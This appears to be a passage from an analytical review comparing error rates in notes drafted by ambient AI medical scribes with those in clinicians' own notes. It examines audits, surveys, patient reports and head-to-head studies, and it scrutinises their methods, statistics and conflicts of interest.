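Scripted consultations with actors make it easy to compare products, but real consultations are often longer and less orderly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined a scribe in ordinary use at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians who had volunteered for the pilot used it for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts themselves, usually on the day of the visit.

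The physicians reported omissions in 18 per cent of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 per cent. A further 9.3 per cent contained "accidental inclusions", real details from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or should have left out. In one draft, the scribe listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In 114 drafts (32 per cent), the physician rated at least one error above zero for potential harm.

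Nineteen drafts (5.3 per cent) had an error that could cause serious harm. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of the 41 hallucinations but only 7 of the 64 omissions. These numbers are small, but Asgari and colleagues also found that hallucinations were more often severe than omissions.

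These rates are probably too low. The physicians rated the drafts from memory, a median of almost four hours after the visit, without checking them against a recording. As volunteers, they may also have been unusually keen on the technology. They chose which drafts to rate, and most did not meet the target for ratings.

The four audits of scribe products differ in almost every respect that affects an error rate:

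| Study | Period of testing | Notes | Who looked for errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | June and August 2026 | 565 | Language models, with samples checked by clinicians | 31.3% of notes had a verified error |
| Biro and colleagues | Before August 2024 | 44 | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | 70% of notes had an error; 2.9 errors per note |
| Anderson and colleagues | December 2024 to February 2025 | 70 | Researchers with lists of key elements | 26.3% of key elements were missing or incorrect |
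| Taylor and colleagues | July and August 2024 | 356 | The physicians who had seen the patients | 32% of notes had an error; 5.3% had a serious one |

Fox and colleagues used strict reviewers with full transcripts, whereas the physicians in California counted even slight errors but relied on memory, so the similar figures of 31.3 and 32 per cent do not confirm each other. The fall from 70 per cent in the oldest study to 31.3 per cent in the newest also does not prove that scribes have improved, because the products, consultations and review standards all changed.

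The share of errors that are omissions also varies between studies. Omissions made up only 23.1 per cent of the errors that Fox and colleagues reported, far below the shares in the studies by Biro and Anderson. Their reviewing models accepted suspected fabrications much more often than suspected omissions, which could explain much of the gap. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4 per cent of notes, close to the 18 per cent that Taylor and colleagues reported.

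### Surveys and reports from patients

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. From November 2024 to January 2025, one group had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, another to Nabla's, and a third worked as usual. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits. In a survey, they said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns, so mistakes about a patient's sex occur in real visits as well as in laboratory tests.

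The trial recorded one mild adverse event. This is reassuring about obvious, immediate harm, but an allergy missing from a note might do no damage until another doctor prescribes the drug months later. The trial compared time spent on notes and measures of burnout between the groups, but reviewers did not count errors in any group's notes, so the randomised comparison does not show whether the scribes changed the error rate.

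*Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, found 141 scribe users among 1,003 respondents. Of these users, 32 per cent saw errors often or always, and 14 per cent reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55 per cent considered the scribe's output better than their standard notes, which is compatible with these error reports because a fuller and better organised note can still contain a wrong dose. Users most often associated errors with consultations involving several people, complex histories or languages other than English, which the simulated audits hardly covered.

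Some patients have found errors that their clinicians missed. Healthwatch, the patient watchdog for England, includes 44 accounts from an open survey in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction. Another found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so a patient was told that they had nerve damage. Another recorded advice to continue taking the antidepressant Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

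These cases confirm that serious errors reach patients, but people who choose to describe their experience are not a representative sample. Many patients would not know that a scribe had caused an error. In the watchdog's poll, nearly 90 per cent of the 2,795 people with a recent appointment said they were not aware of a scribe being used. England's health service uses 27 scribes, according to Stanciuc, so results for three anonymous products may not apply to the rest.

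Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes. The audits by Fox, Biro, Anderson and Taylor do not resolve this, because none had clinicians document the same consultations for the same reviewers to check. A scribe with errors in 31.3 per cent of its notes could therefore be more or less accurate than the doctor whose notes it replaces.

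## How often do clinicians' own notes contain errors?

According to Asgari and colleagues, a clinician's note contains on average at least one error and four omissions. They took these numbers from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), a study of doctors' notes on the 57 PriMock57 consultations. The numbers cover only part of each note, and the doctors who counted the errors often disagreed.

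### What five doctors found in 57 human notes

The doctor who conducted each mock consultation also wrote a note of it. Moramarco and colleagues, most of whom worked for the digital health company Babylon, paid five general practitioners to listen to recordings of all 57 consultations. For each consultation, the practitioners corrected five notes in random order, one by the doctor and four by computer models, without knowing that a person had written any of them. They listed incorrect statements (sentences with at least one factual error) and omissions (medical facts that should have been in the note).

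The doctors' notes had an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions, while the models' notes had 3.9 and 6.6. The doctors' notes were also shorter, at 16.9 sentences against 21.5. These results are weak evidence about current AI scribes, because the models were versions of BART, an older and much smaller language model, and the researchers deliberately varied them to obtain a wide range of errors. The models also worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes such as "stole" for "stool", whereas the doctors had spoken to the patients.

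The practitioners judged only the subjective part of each SOAP note, because the models wrote only that part. The human figures therefore leave out errors in the examination findings, the diagnosis or the plan. The two averages also overlap, because one mistake can count in both. If a note said "No blood in stool" about a patient who had seen streaks of blood when wiping, the practitioners were instructed to record both an incorrect statement and an omission. The averages include errors of every severity, not only those the practitioners marked as critical.

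Agreement between the practitioners was weak. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.54 for their counts of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, both below the 0.667 that Moramarco and colleagues cite as the lowest acceptable value. Some practitioners expected a thorough note and others only the most important facts, so a different group of five could have counted a very different number of omissions.

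A lead clinician on the research team re-examined two of the human notes and confirmed both alleged errors in the first. The note described the patient's vomit as "mainly bilious", a word the patient had not used, and reported that his wife and children had been vomiting when only one child had.

In the second note, the lead clinician rejected every alleged error, mostly because the doctor's inference was reasonable. For example, the doctor had written diabetes mellitus, the common form of diabetes, although the patient hadn't specified the type. Rejecting every error looks generous, because the note also said that the patient couldn't remember the last check-up for diabetes or blood pressure. In the recording, the patient had forgotten only the blood pressure check and mentioned a blood test three weeks earlier. Two notes are too few to estimate how many of the alleged errors were real,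 but the average of 1.3 evidently includes some inferences that a competent colleague would accept.

### The claim that GPT-4 makes fewer errors than people

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can achieve "sub-human clinical error rates". They compare the major errors in their two best experiments with the human errors of every severity that Moramarco and colleagues counted. The table shows both major errors and errors of every severity for GPT-4.

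| Notes | False or unsupported statements per note (major) | Omissions per note (major) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, subjective part only | 1.3 (not stated) | 3.9 (not stated) |
| GPT-4, experiment 8 | 0.32 (0.04) | 3.4 (0.4) |
| GPT-4, experiment 11 | 0.12 (0.08) | 2.2 (0) |
| Average of all 18 experiments | 0.42 (0.19) | 3.8 (0.64) |

With errors of every severity included, GPT-4 still makes far fewer false statements than the doctors. But its advantage in omissions is smaller, at 3.4 against the doctors' 3.9 in experiment 8, and almost disappears when all the experiments are averaged.

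Even these numbers are not directly comparable. GPT-4 wrote whole notes, which gave it more opportunities for error than the subjective part alone, but it worked from accurate typed transcripts. Asgari and colleagues counted omitted transcript sentences, while Moramarco and colleagues counted omitted facts. A senior clinician settled disagreements about GPT-4's notes, whereas the human averages include errors that only one of the five practitioners saw. It is unclear whether these differences favour GPT-4 or the doctors overall.

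Experiment 17 allows a fairer comparison, because clinicians wrote notes from transcripts and reviewers checked them in the same way as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations than those of experiment 8, but fewer omissions. Experiment 8 had only one major hallucination, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations about ten to one in experiment 8, so the clinicians may well have made fewer errors in total.

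The experiment therefore weakly supports the claim for hallucinations and contradicts it for omissions. It also doesn't show how accurately doctors document their own patients, because the clinicians were members of TORTUS's team summarising a transcript of a consultation they hadn't conducted.

### Notes compared with what happened in the visit

Several research groups have compared doctors' notes with recordings or direct observation. Weiner, Wang and colleagues, in *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), used actors who posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians. The notes contained 636 errors. Of these, 455 were findings the physician did not write down, and 181 were written findings that "did not take place". Ninety per cent of the notes had at least one error.

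That makes 4.3 omissions and 1.7 unsupported findings per note, close to the 3.9 and 1.3 in the PriMock57 notes. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because the studies covered different parts of the note and used different methods. The 90 per cent figure also doesn't prove that doctors are less accurate than the scribes Fox and colleagues tested, because their study counted only important errors that remained after strict checking.

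Some of the human errors made the visit look more thorough than it was, which supported a higher bill. Saul Weiner and colleagues found that 21 notes justified a higher bill than the recording of the visit did, while only 4 justified a lower one.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) studied nine trainee emergency physicians in the United States. Observers told the physicians that the study was about how they spent their time, then followed them through 180 patient visits. The researchers then checked the review of systems, which lists the symptoms the physician asked about in each part of the body, and the physical examination in each note.

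The researchers could confirm only 38.5 per cent of the body systems that the notes listed as reviewed. Much of the gap came from a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have reviewed all 14. Without that phrase, the confirmed share was 54.2 per cent. The confirmed share for the physical examination was 53.2 per cent. Human scribes helped with about half of the notes, and those notes were no more accurate than the rest.

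The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with digestive, urinary or genital symptoms, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat, but only 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. This pattern makes immediate harm less likely, but a later doctor could still rely on a normal finding that nobody had checked.

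An unconfirmed entry was not necessarily false, because most of the observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a quick examination, and the physicians sometimes saw patients without them. The sample was small and came from a single training programme. Three of the original twelve physicians withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been better or worse than the rest.

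*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in ordinary primary care, using video recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians in the US veterans' health service. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the researchers could not verify in the transcript. When a clinician raised a psychological or social issue, 92 per cent of the notes included it, but when the patient raised one, only 45 per cent did. The notes still averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy on the PDQI-9, so notes written by humans can also score well on this scale despite containing errors.

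In *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025), researchers filmed 135 bedside visits during surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. On these rounds, an intern usually writes the note while a senior doctor leads the discussion. Clinicians identified 1,230 major points, meaning those likely to affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if nobody wrote them down. The interns recorded 67.6 per cent correctly, omitted 28.3 per cent and recorded 4.1 per cent incorrectly. The 32.4 per cent omission rate in the abstract includes the incorrect entries.

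Some of the incorrect entries reversed what the team had said. A doctor wanted to remove a urinary drain because of the infection risk, but the intern wrote that the catheter and drain were to stay. Another note recorded 600 mL of fluid from a stomach tube instead of 100 mL.

The four commercial scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested missed or distorted 21.3 per cent of key elements, compared with 32.4 per cent for the interns. But the scribes processed recordings of simulated consultations, while the interns had to follow a busy team around a ward. The interns' accuracy also varied widely, from 35.5 to 88.9 per cent of major points recorded correctly, so a scribe could be more accurate than some interns and less accurate than others. Treloar and colleagues found no link between accuracy and experience.

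### Errors in dictated notes

Doctors dictated notes to speech-recognition software long before AI scribes existed. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from 2016 as the software produced a text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription of the dictation.

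| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 7.4 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 17 (7.8%) |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the meaning of the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. This definition is somewhat broader than that of a major error. In one note, the software turned "disagreed with this recommendation" into "did agree". In another, the words "as needed" disappeared from an instruction for the opioid oxycodone, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored them.

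The 7.8 per cent covers only signed notes with significant transcription errors, because Zhou and colleagues checked only whether the note matched the dictation. If a physician dictated the wrong dose or forgot to mention an allergy, a note that matched the dictation still counted as correct. The researchers probably missed some transcription errors too. In a subset of 33 notes, each of the two people marking errors overlooked about a fifth of those the other found.

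### Copied text and templates

Much of the text in clinicians' notes comes from earlier notes or from templates, which supply ready-made text such as a list of normal examination findings. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes and found that half of the words duplicated earlier notes. In 2018, clinicians at one American medical centre typed only 29.4 per cent of the text of their outpatient notes, according to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. Templates supplied 55.9 per cent, and 14.7 per cent was copied.

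Copying text from earlier notes is risky mainly because a correct statement can become false by the next day. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied text in 173 notes that trainee doctors wrote in an intensive care unit in 2022. They compared it with prescriptions, scans and other records from the 24 hours before the doctor finished the note. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86 per cent of the notes had at least one. One note included the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. Another described the sedating drug quetiapine as withheld when the patient was still receiving it.

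It is less clear how many of these errors came from copying. Omissions made up 61 per cent of the errors, but notes with a larger share of copied text did not have more omissions. They did have more outdated statements, which made up 11 per cent of the errors. A single reviewer checked the copied text without seeing the rest of the note, so some items counted as missing may have been in the parts the doctor typed.

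In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted forgetting to update text they had copied, especially in hectic environments. Billing rules also add unnecessary text. A surgeon in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, a 2026 study of US hospital work, described writing templates to meet financial and legal requirements. One requirement was a separate skin examination, which the surgeon considered clinically arbitrary.

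### Errors that patients find

Patients can recognise some errors that a recording of the visit would not reveal, such as a wrong medical history. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems in 2017, before AI scribes were common. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one of their notes in the past year, 21.1 per cent said they had found a mistake. Of those, 42.3 per cent (8.9 per cent of all the readers) considered it somewhat or very serious.

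The very serious mistakes included a tenfold error in an infusion dose and the wrong eye listed for a planned operation. Twenty-three patients reported that their notes contained someone else's information, and others said their notes described examinations that had never happened.

These percentages are shares of patients, not of notes. Most of the patients had read several notes, and those who had read four or more were almost three times as likely to report a mistake as those who had read one. Bell and colleagues did not verify the reported mistakes, and only 21.7 per cent of the invited patients responded. Patients also miss errors. Among those who worked in health care, 30.9 per cent reported a mistake, compared with 19.4 per cent of the others, probably because the health care workers understood more of what they read.

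The rate also depends on which patients respond. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8 per cent of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a Swedish national survey, half of the respondents who had received mental health care reported an error, and about a third reported an omission.

### Which human errors resemble hallucinations

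Clinicians' notes contain many statements that a transcript does not support, but these have different causes. The table gives examples from the studies by Moramarco, Berdahl, Treloar and Grattan, and uses Asgari and colleagues' categories where they fit.

| Entry in the note | What the researchers found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies nausea or vomiting" | The patient said she still felt nauseous | Error, like a negation |
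| Wife and children vomiting | Only one child had vomited | Error, like one of context |
| Ear, nose and throat examination | Observers saw no such examination | Probably an error, like a fabrication |
| "No new imaging" | The line was two days old | Error, from outdated text |
| Diabetes mellitus | The patient had not specified the type | Legitimate inference |
| "Respirations unlabored" | Observers could not verify it | Legitimate if the doctor watched the patient breathe |

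A template that fills in normal findings and a language model that fills in an empty heading can both produce a plausible record of an examination that nobody carried out. The doctor is responsible for deleting the findings that don't apply.

Some errors in clinicians' notes are deliberate. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a 2026 interview study, a nurse described rating patients' risk higher than it was so that a doctor would approve restraints. Such a rating would mislead a reader as much as a language model's hallucination, but better transcription or a better prompt would not prevent it.

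Doctors and scribes cannot always be judged by the transcript alone, mainly because doctors can see a rash, listen to a chest or read an old test result without saying anything. Berdahl and colleagues allowed for this by leaving out findings that an observer could not check, such as unlaboured breathing. These were the only findings recorded for 16 per cent of the body systems listed as examined. Audio recordings and transcripts don't capture silent examinations, so some of the unsupported findings in the two studies led by Saul Weiner and Michael Weiner may have been correct.

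A finding that nobody said aloud is much more credible in a doctor's note than in one written by a scribe that has only the audio. Observers confirmed 34 of the 38 heart and lung examinations that the emergency physicians recorded for patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

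## Who makes fewer errors when both document the same consultation?

Direct comparisons of AI scribes and clinicians have produced conflicting results. Clinicians' notes scored higher in two studies in which the clinicians, like the scribes, worked from a recording. The scribes' notes scored higher in three other studies, in which clinicians wrote notes in their usual way. Most of these studies rated the overall quality of the notes instead of counting errors, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

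### Clinicians working from a recording

Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI scribes for the US Veterans Health Administration. They recorded five simulated primary-care visits with trained actors as patients. The scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, then wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

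According to Federal Practitioner, the visits were for acute low back pain, chest pain and newly diagnosed diabetes, along with a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of a patient with heart failure. Some recordings were hard to follow. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another, according to NEJM Clinician, both the patient and the clinician wore masks. Each visit had 11 AI notes and three human notes. Six raters, who did not know which notes were written by AI, scored them on the modified PDQI-9, a ten-item quality scale with a maximum of 50 points.

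The human notes scored higher on average for all five visits. The gap was largest for the noisy back-pain visit, where the humans averaged 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3. A score of 20.3 is about two out of five per item, and the lowest possible total is 10. According to a news report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, the humans' lead was statistically significant for three of the five visits, including the one for chest pain, so chance could explain their lead in the other two.

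The noisy visit has a large effect on the overall result. Across all the visits, the scribes' largest deficits were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness (HealthDay, 2026), so the average deficit per item cannot have been more than about 1.05 points. If the five visits had equal weight, the noisy one contributed 0.47 points (23.5 points divided by ten items and five visits), or at least about 45 per cent of the average deficit. The study is therefore strong evidence that noise can badly damage a scribe's note, but weaker evidence about how scribes perform in a quiet consulting room.

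The averages could also hide large differences between the 11 products. Contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a buyer cannot tell whether every scribe failed in the noisy visit or some performed well. The researchers declared no ties to scribe companies, and two disclosed that they worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found a much smaller gap. They evaluated a scribe made by Suki, a company to which they all had ties. They used 97 recordings of real outpatient visits from October 2024, in general medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, orthopaedics and cardiology. In each specialty, one physician who had not seen the patients wrote notes from the same recordings and transcripts that the software used. Two reviewers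 from the specialty then scored each note without knowing who or what had written it.

The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 for quality and the scribe's 4.20. Reviewers marked a hallucination in 20 per cent of the physicians' notes and 31 per cent of the scribe's. Yet they preferred the scribe's note 47 per cent of the time and the physician's 39 per cent. They rated the scribe's notes as more thorough and better organised, and the physicians' as more accurate, concise and consistent.

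The difference in hallucinations is less certain than the reported p-value implies. Palm and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about once in 100 such studies if the two kinds of note were equally prone to hallucination. A simple calculation gives that value if it treats all 194 reviews of each kind of note as independent, but each note was reviewed twice. Counting each note once, with 97 of each kind, gives about 0.08, although a test that paired the two notes from each consultation might give a lower value.

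The yes-or-no question about hallucinations also doesn't measure how many a note contained or how serious they were. Fox and colleagues argue that when a review standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product. The physicians had the transcript in front of them, so it would be surprising if one in five of their notes contained a dangerous fabrication.

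Suki's selection of visits probably helped the scribe. The company screened 930 visits and found only 126 eligible, partly because it excluded recordings with very poor sound. The test therefore left out the conditions in which the scribes in the Veterans Health Administration study did worst.

### Clinicians writing notes in their usual way

Foo and colleagues made this comparison in Australian general practice. Two experienced general practitioners each conducted two simulated consultations, which covered women's health, mental health, urgent care and a complex chronic illness. They typed their notes in Microsoft Word on a laptop while four commercial AI scribes took audio from separate microphones. Three other general practitioners watched a video of each consultation and scored its five notes on the modified PDQI-9, without being told that a person had written one of them.

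The doctors' notes had the lowest average score, 38 out of 50, while the scribes' averages were 40, 44, 44 and 45. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The scores also depended heavily on the rater:

| Rater | Doctors' notes | Range of the four scribes' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 32 to 44 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 to 49 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 to 46 |

Rater 2 gave at least one of the doctors' notes the full 50 points, but Rater 1 gave none of them more than 34. Without Rater 1, the doctors' average would be 43, one point below the lowest-scoring scribe. Foo and colleagues suspect that raters favoured notes that resembled their own. Raters who usually saw patients with a mixture of physical and mental problems, for example, preferred longer notes.

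The note-writers differed significantly in accuracy, thoroughness, succinctness and freedom from hallucination. The follow-up tests mainly separated one scribe from the other note-writers, so the results do not show that the scribes as a group beat the doctors on all four. That scribe scored best for accuracy and thoroughness but poorly for succinctness. The doctors came second to last on freedom from hallucination, ahead of one scribe. The statistical test also appears to treat all 60 scores as independent, although they came from only four consultations, so the differences are less certain than their p-values suggest.

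Two of the five authors advise Lyrebird Health, which sells an AI scribe. The paper does not name the products, so readers cannot check whether Lyrebird's was one of them or how it scored. The two authors' ties to the company are a reason for caution, although the raters did not know which product had written which note.

A small hospital trial found a similar difference in real consultations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering one outpatient appointment, with one note written by a clinician and the other by an AI scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe scored higher on organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The difference in accuracy is only about three points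 across the 18 pairs, so one or two notes could have produced it.

The most one-sided result comes from Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a 2026 preprint, compared a scribe's notes of 49 real encounters with the notes clinicians wrote by hand at the time. The scribe worked from raw audio, without speaker labels or correction by a clinician. Its notes scored higher in 48 encounters and tied in one, averaging 4.9 out of 5 against 2.9 for the handwritten notes.

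The preprint also graded errors in both kinds of note with the same classification. It estimates that moderate-to-severe hallucinations, distortions and omissions were each at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. If this holds in other hospitals, the scribe would prevent many more errors than it causes. But the estimate is based on only 49 encounters at one hospital, which makes it uncertain, particularly for rare errors. If the scribe made only one or two serious errors, one more could change the ratio greatly.

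The preprint gives a 97.1 per cent "posterior probability" that the scribe's documentation was better, with a range from 91.0 to 99.8 per cent. This looks like an estimate of how often the scribe's note would be better in a similar encounter, since it was better in 48 of 49 encounters, or 98 per cent. It does not mean there is a 97 per cent chance that scribes are better than clinicians in general.

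### Why the results conflict

| Study | Consultations | How clinicians wrote their notes | Clinicians' score | Scribes' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 5 simulated | From a recording | 43.8 of 50 in the noisy visit | 20.3 of 50 in the noisy visit |
| Palm and colleagues | 97 real | From a recording and transcript | 4.25 of 5 | 4.20 of 5 |
| Foo and colleagues | 4 simulated | Typed for their own consultations | 38 of 50 | 40 to 45 of 50 |
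| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | 18 real | In their current practice | 34.6 of 40 | 37.06 of 40 |
| *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* | 49 real | By hand at the time | 2.9 of 5 | 4.9 of 5 |

The conditions in which the clinicians wrote probably explain much of the conflict. A clinician working from a recording can concentrate on the note, whereas a doctor seeing a patient must also examine, reassure and explain, and may write only what seems necessary before the next patient arrives. Writing by hand makes a long note slower still. These pressures are likely to reduce thoroughness and organisation, the two items on which the clinicians in the outpatient trial fell furthest behind.

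A health service considering an AI scribe mainly needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with those its own clinicians write under normal pressure. The Groote Schuur and outpatient comparisons come closest to measuring this, although both are small. The studies with recordings show what a careful person can get from the same audio, so they are more useful for judging how much the technology could improve.

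Sound quality also matters. In the Veterans Health Administration study, AI scribes trailed people most on thoroughness, whereas Palm and colleagues found that the scribe did better on that item. Noise is a plausible reason, because a scribe cannot document speech it fails to pick up, and people are often good at following speech in a noisy room. However, the Groote Schuur scribe worked from raw hospital audio and still easily outperformed people. Difficult recordings therefore cannot explain every result, and some products may handle them much better than others.

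The definition of hallucination can count against clinicians who were present. In the study by Foo and colleagues, one doctor recorded a plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit without having mentioned it to the patient. The raters counted this as a hallucination, although the doctor may well have intended to do it and the note would help whoever saw the patient next. The physicians in the Suki study could not add private plans or unspoken observations, because they had never met the patients.

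The same problem could affect the Groote Schuur result if reviewers counted clinicians' unspoken findings as hallucinations. This would not explain why the handwritten notes also had many more omissions than the scribe's notes.

Several comparisons depend on very few human writers. In the Suki study, one physician wrote all the notes in each specialty, so a preference for the human notes in paediatrics, for example, may only mean that the paediatrician wrote well. Foo and colleagues used two doctors. So few writers cannot represent clinicians in general, especially since accuracy varies widely between doctors, as it did among the interns whom Treloar and colleagues filmed.

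### Quality scores are not error rates

The PDQI-9 adds up scores for qualities that differ greatly in their importance for safety, so the less safe of two notes can get the higher total. A note that records an aspirin allergy the patient does not have, but is otherwise excellent, might get three points for accuracy, two for freedom from hallucination and five for each of the other eight items, a total of 45. A note that contains nothing false, but is brief and badly organised, might get five points each for accuracy, consistency, freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias, three each for thoroughness and organisation, and four for each of the other four items, a total of 42.

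A total score therefore cannot show which writer made fewer errors. The separate items for accuracy and hallucination are more informative, but raters often disagree about them. Foo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when scores differ mostly because the notes differ, and close to 0 when they differ mostly because of the raters or chance. They considered agreement poor if the coefficient was below 0.50.

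| Item | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 |
| Succinctness | 0.71 |
| Freedom from hallucination | 0.30 |
| Synthesis | 0.08 |
| Freedom from bias | Below 0.001 |

The coefficient of 0.30 for hallucination describes the average of three raters. A standard formula gives the reliability of a single rater:

0.30 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.125

One rater's hallucination score was therefore almost useless for telling these 20 notes apart. This may be partly because the notes differed little. If nearly all notes deserve a high score, most of the variation comes from small differences in how strict the raters are, which is probably why agreement on bias was close to zero. Whatever the reason, such scores are a poor basis for ranking scribes on freedom from hallucination.

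An older study found even weaker agreement for the full scale. Fox and colleagues report that Katherine Walker and colleagues (2017) had 220 emergency department notes, some written by human scribes, rated twice. The scores depended more on the rater than on the note, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Palm and colleagues report high agreement for most items and a value of 0.94 for hallucination. They used a different statistic, which compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread that random scoring would produce. Two raters who gave nearly every note a four or a five would get quite a high value, even if they disagreed about which notes deserved a five. The 0.94 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.30 in the Australian study.

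Suki has since criticised the scale. Its *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* describes a test on 84 paired notes in four specialties, written by two language models the company was considering for its product. The raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, and even their accuracy scores were unreliable. Suki adds that the original validation in 2012 used only nine inpatient notes. The company has a commercial interest in how buyers judge scribes, but its criticism weakens the favourable result its own team had published.

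Unreliable scores can still support some comparisons. Random disagreement tends to average out over many notes and raters, and is unlikely to produce a gap as large as 43.8 versus 20.3. It is a much bigger problem for small differences, such as 4.25 versus 4.20, or for a study with four consultations.

### Comparisons that count errors

Henry Bergman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*. It covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries, each documented by both an AI scribe and a clinician. All the authors worked for the company that makes the scribe. They used the same two methods to find errors in both kinds of note, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate studies.

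Fox and colleagues quote this preprint's error rates for the scribe only. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of the scribe's notes, and clinicians reviewing without such help found them in 6.2 per cent. Neither rate shows who made fewer errors without the same reviewers' findings on the clinicians' notes.

The PriMock57 consultations have notes from both doctors and scribes, but reviewers have applied different standards to them. Fox and colleagues found a verified error in 43.4 per cent of the scribes' notes. Their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), compared 53 of the doctors' notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7. The scribes' lower figure doesn't show that they make fewer errors, because it comes from a review that rejected most suspected errors. For a fair comparison,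 the doctors' notes would have to go through the same procedure.

### Unedited drafts and finished notes

Most of these comparisons are between a scribe's unedited draft and a clinician's finished note. Taylor Anderson, who led the earlier test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that the study of 11 scribes did not examine the edited note "that would actually go into the chart", and knew of no current research that did. Corrections should improve a scribe's result, although a hurried clinician may miss errors that reviewers with more time find.

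Some studies have looked at notes from routine use, where clinicians could add to the text. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which Morey and colleagues compared the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Note quality was similar for adults, but for children it was lower with the AI scribe. Physicians using the AI scribe also typed more of the text themselves and spent longer in the notes, so their extra work may partly explain the similar quality for adults.

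*AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* reports that doctors' ratings of their own notes rose only from 4.02 to 4.05 after they began using AI, but the two sets of notes came from different consultations.

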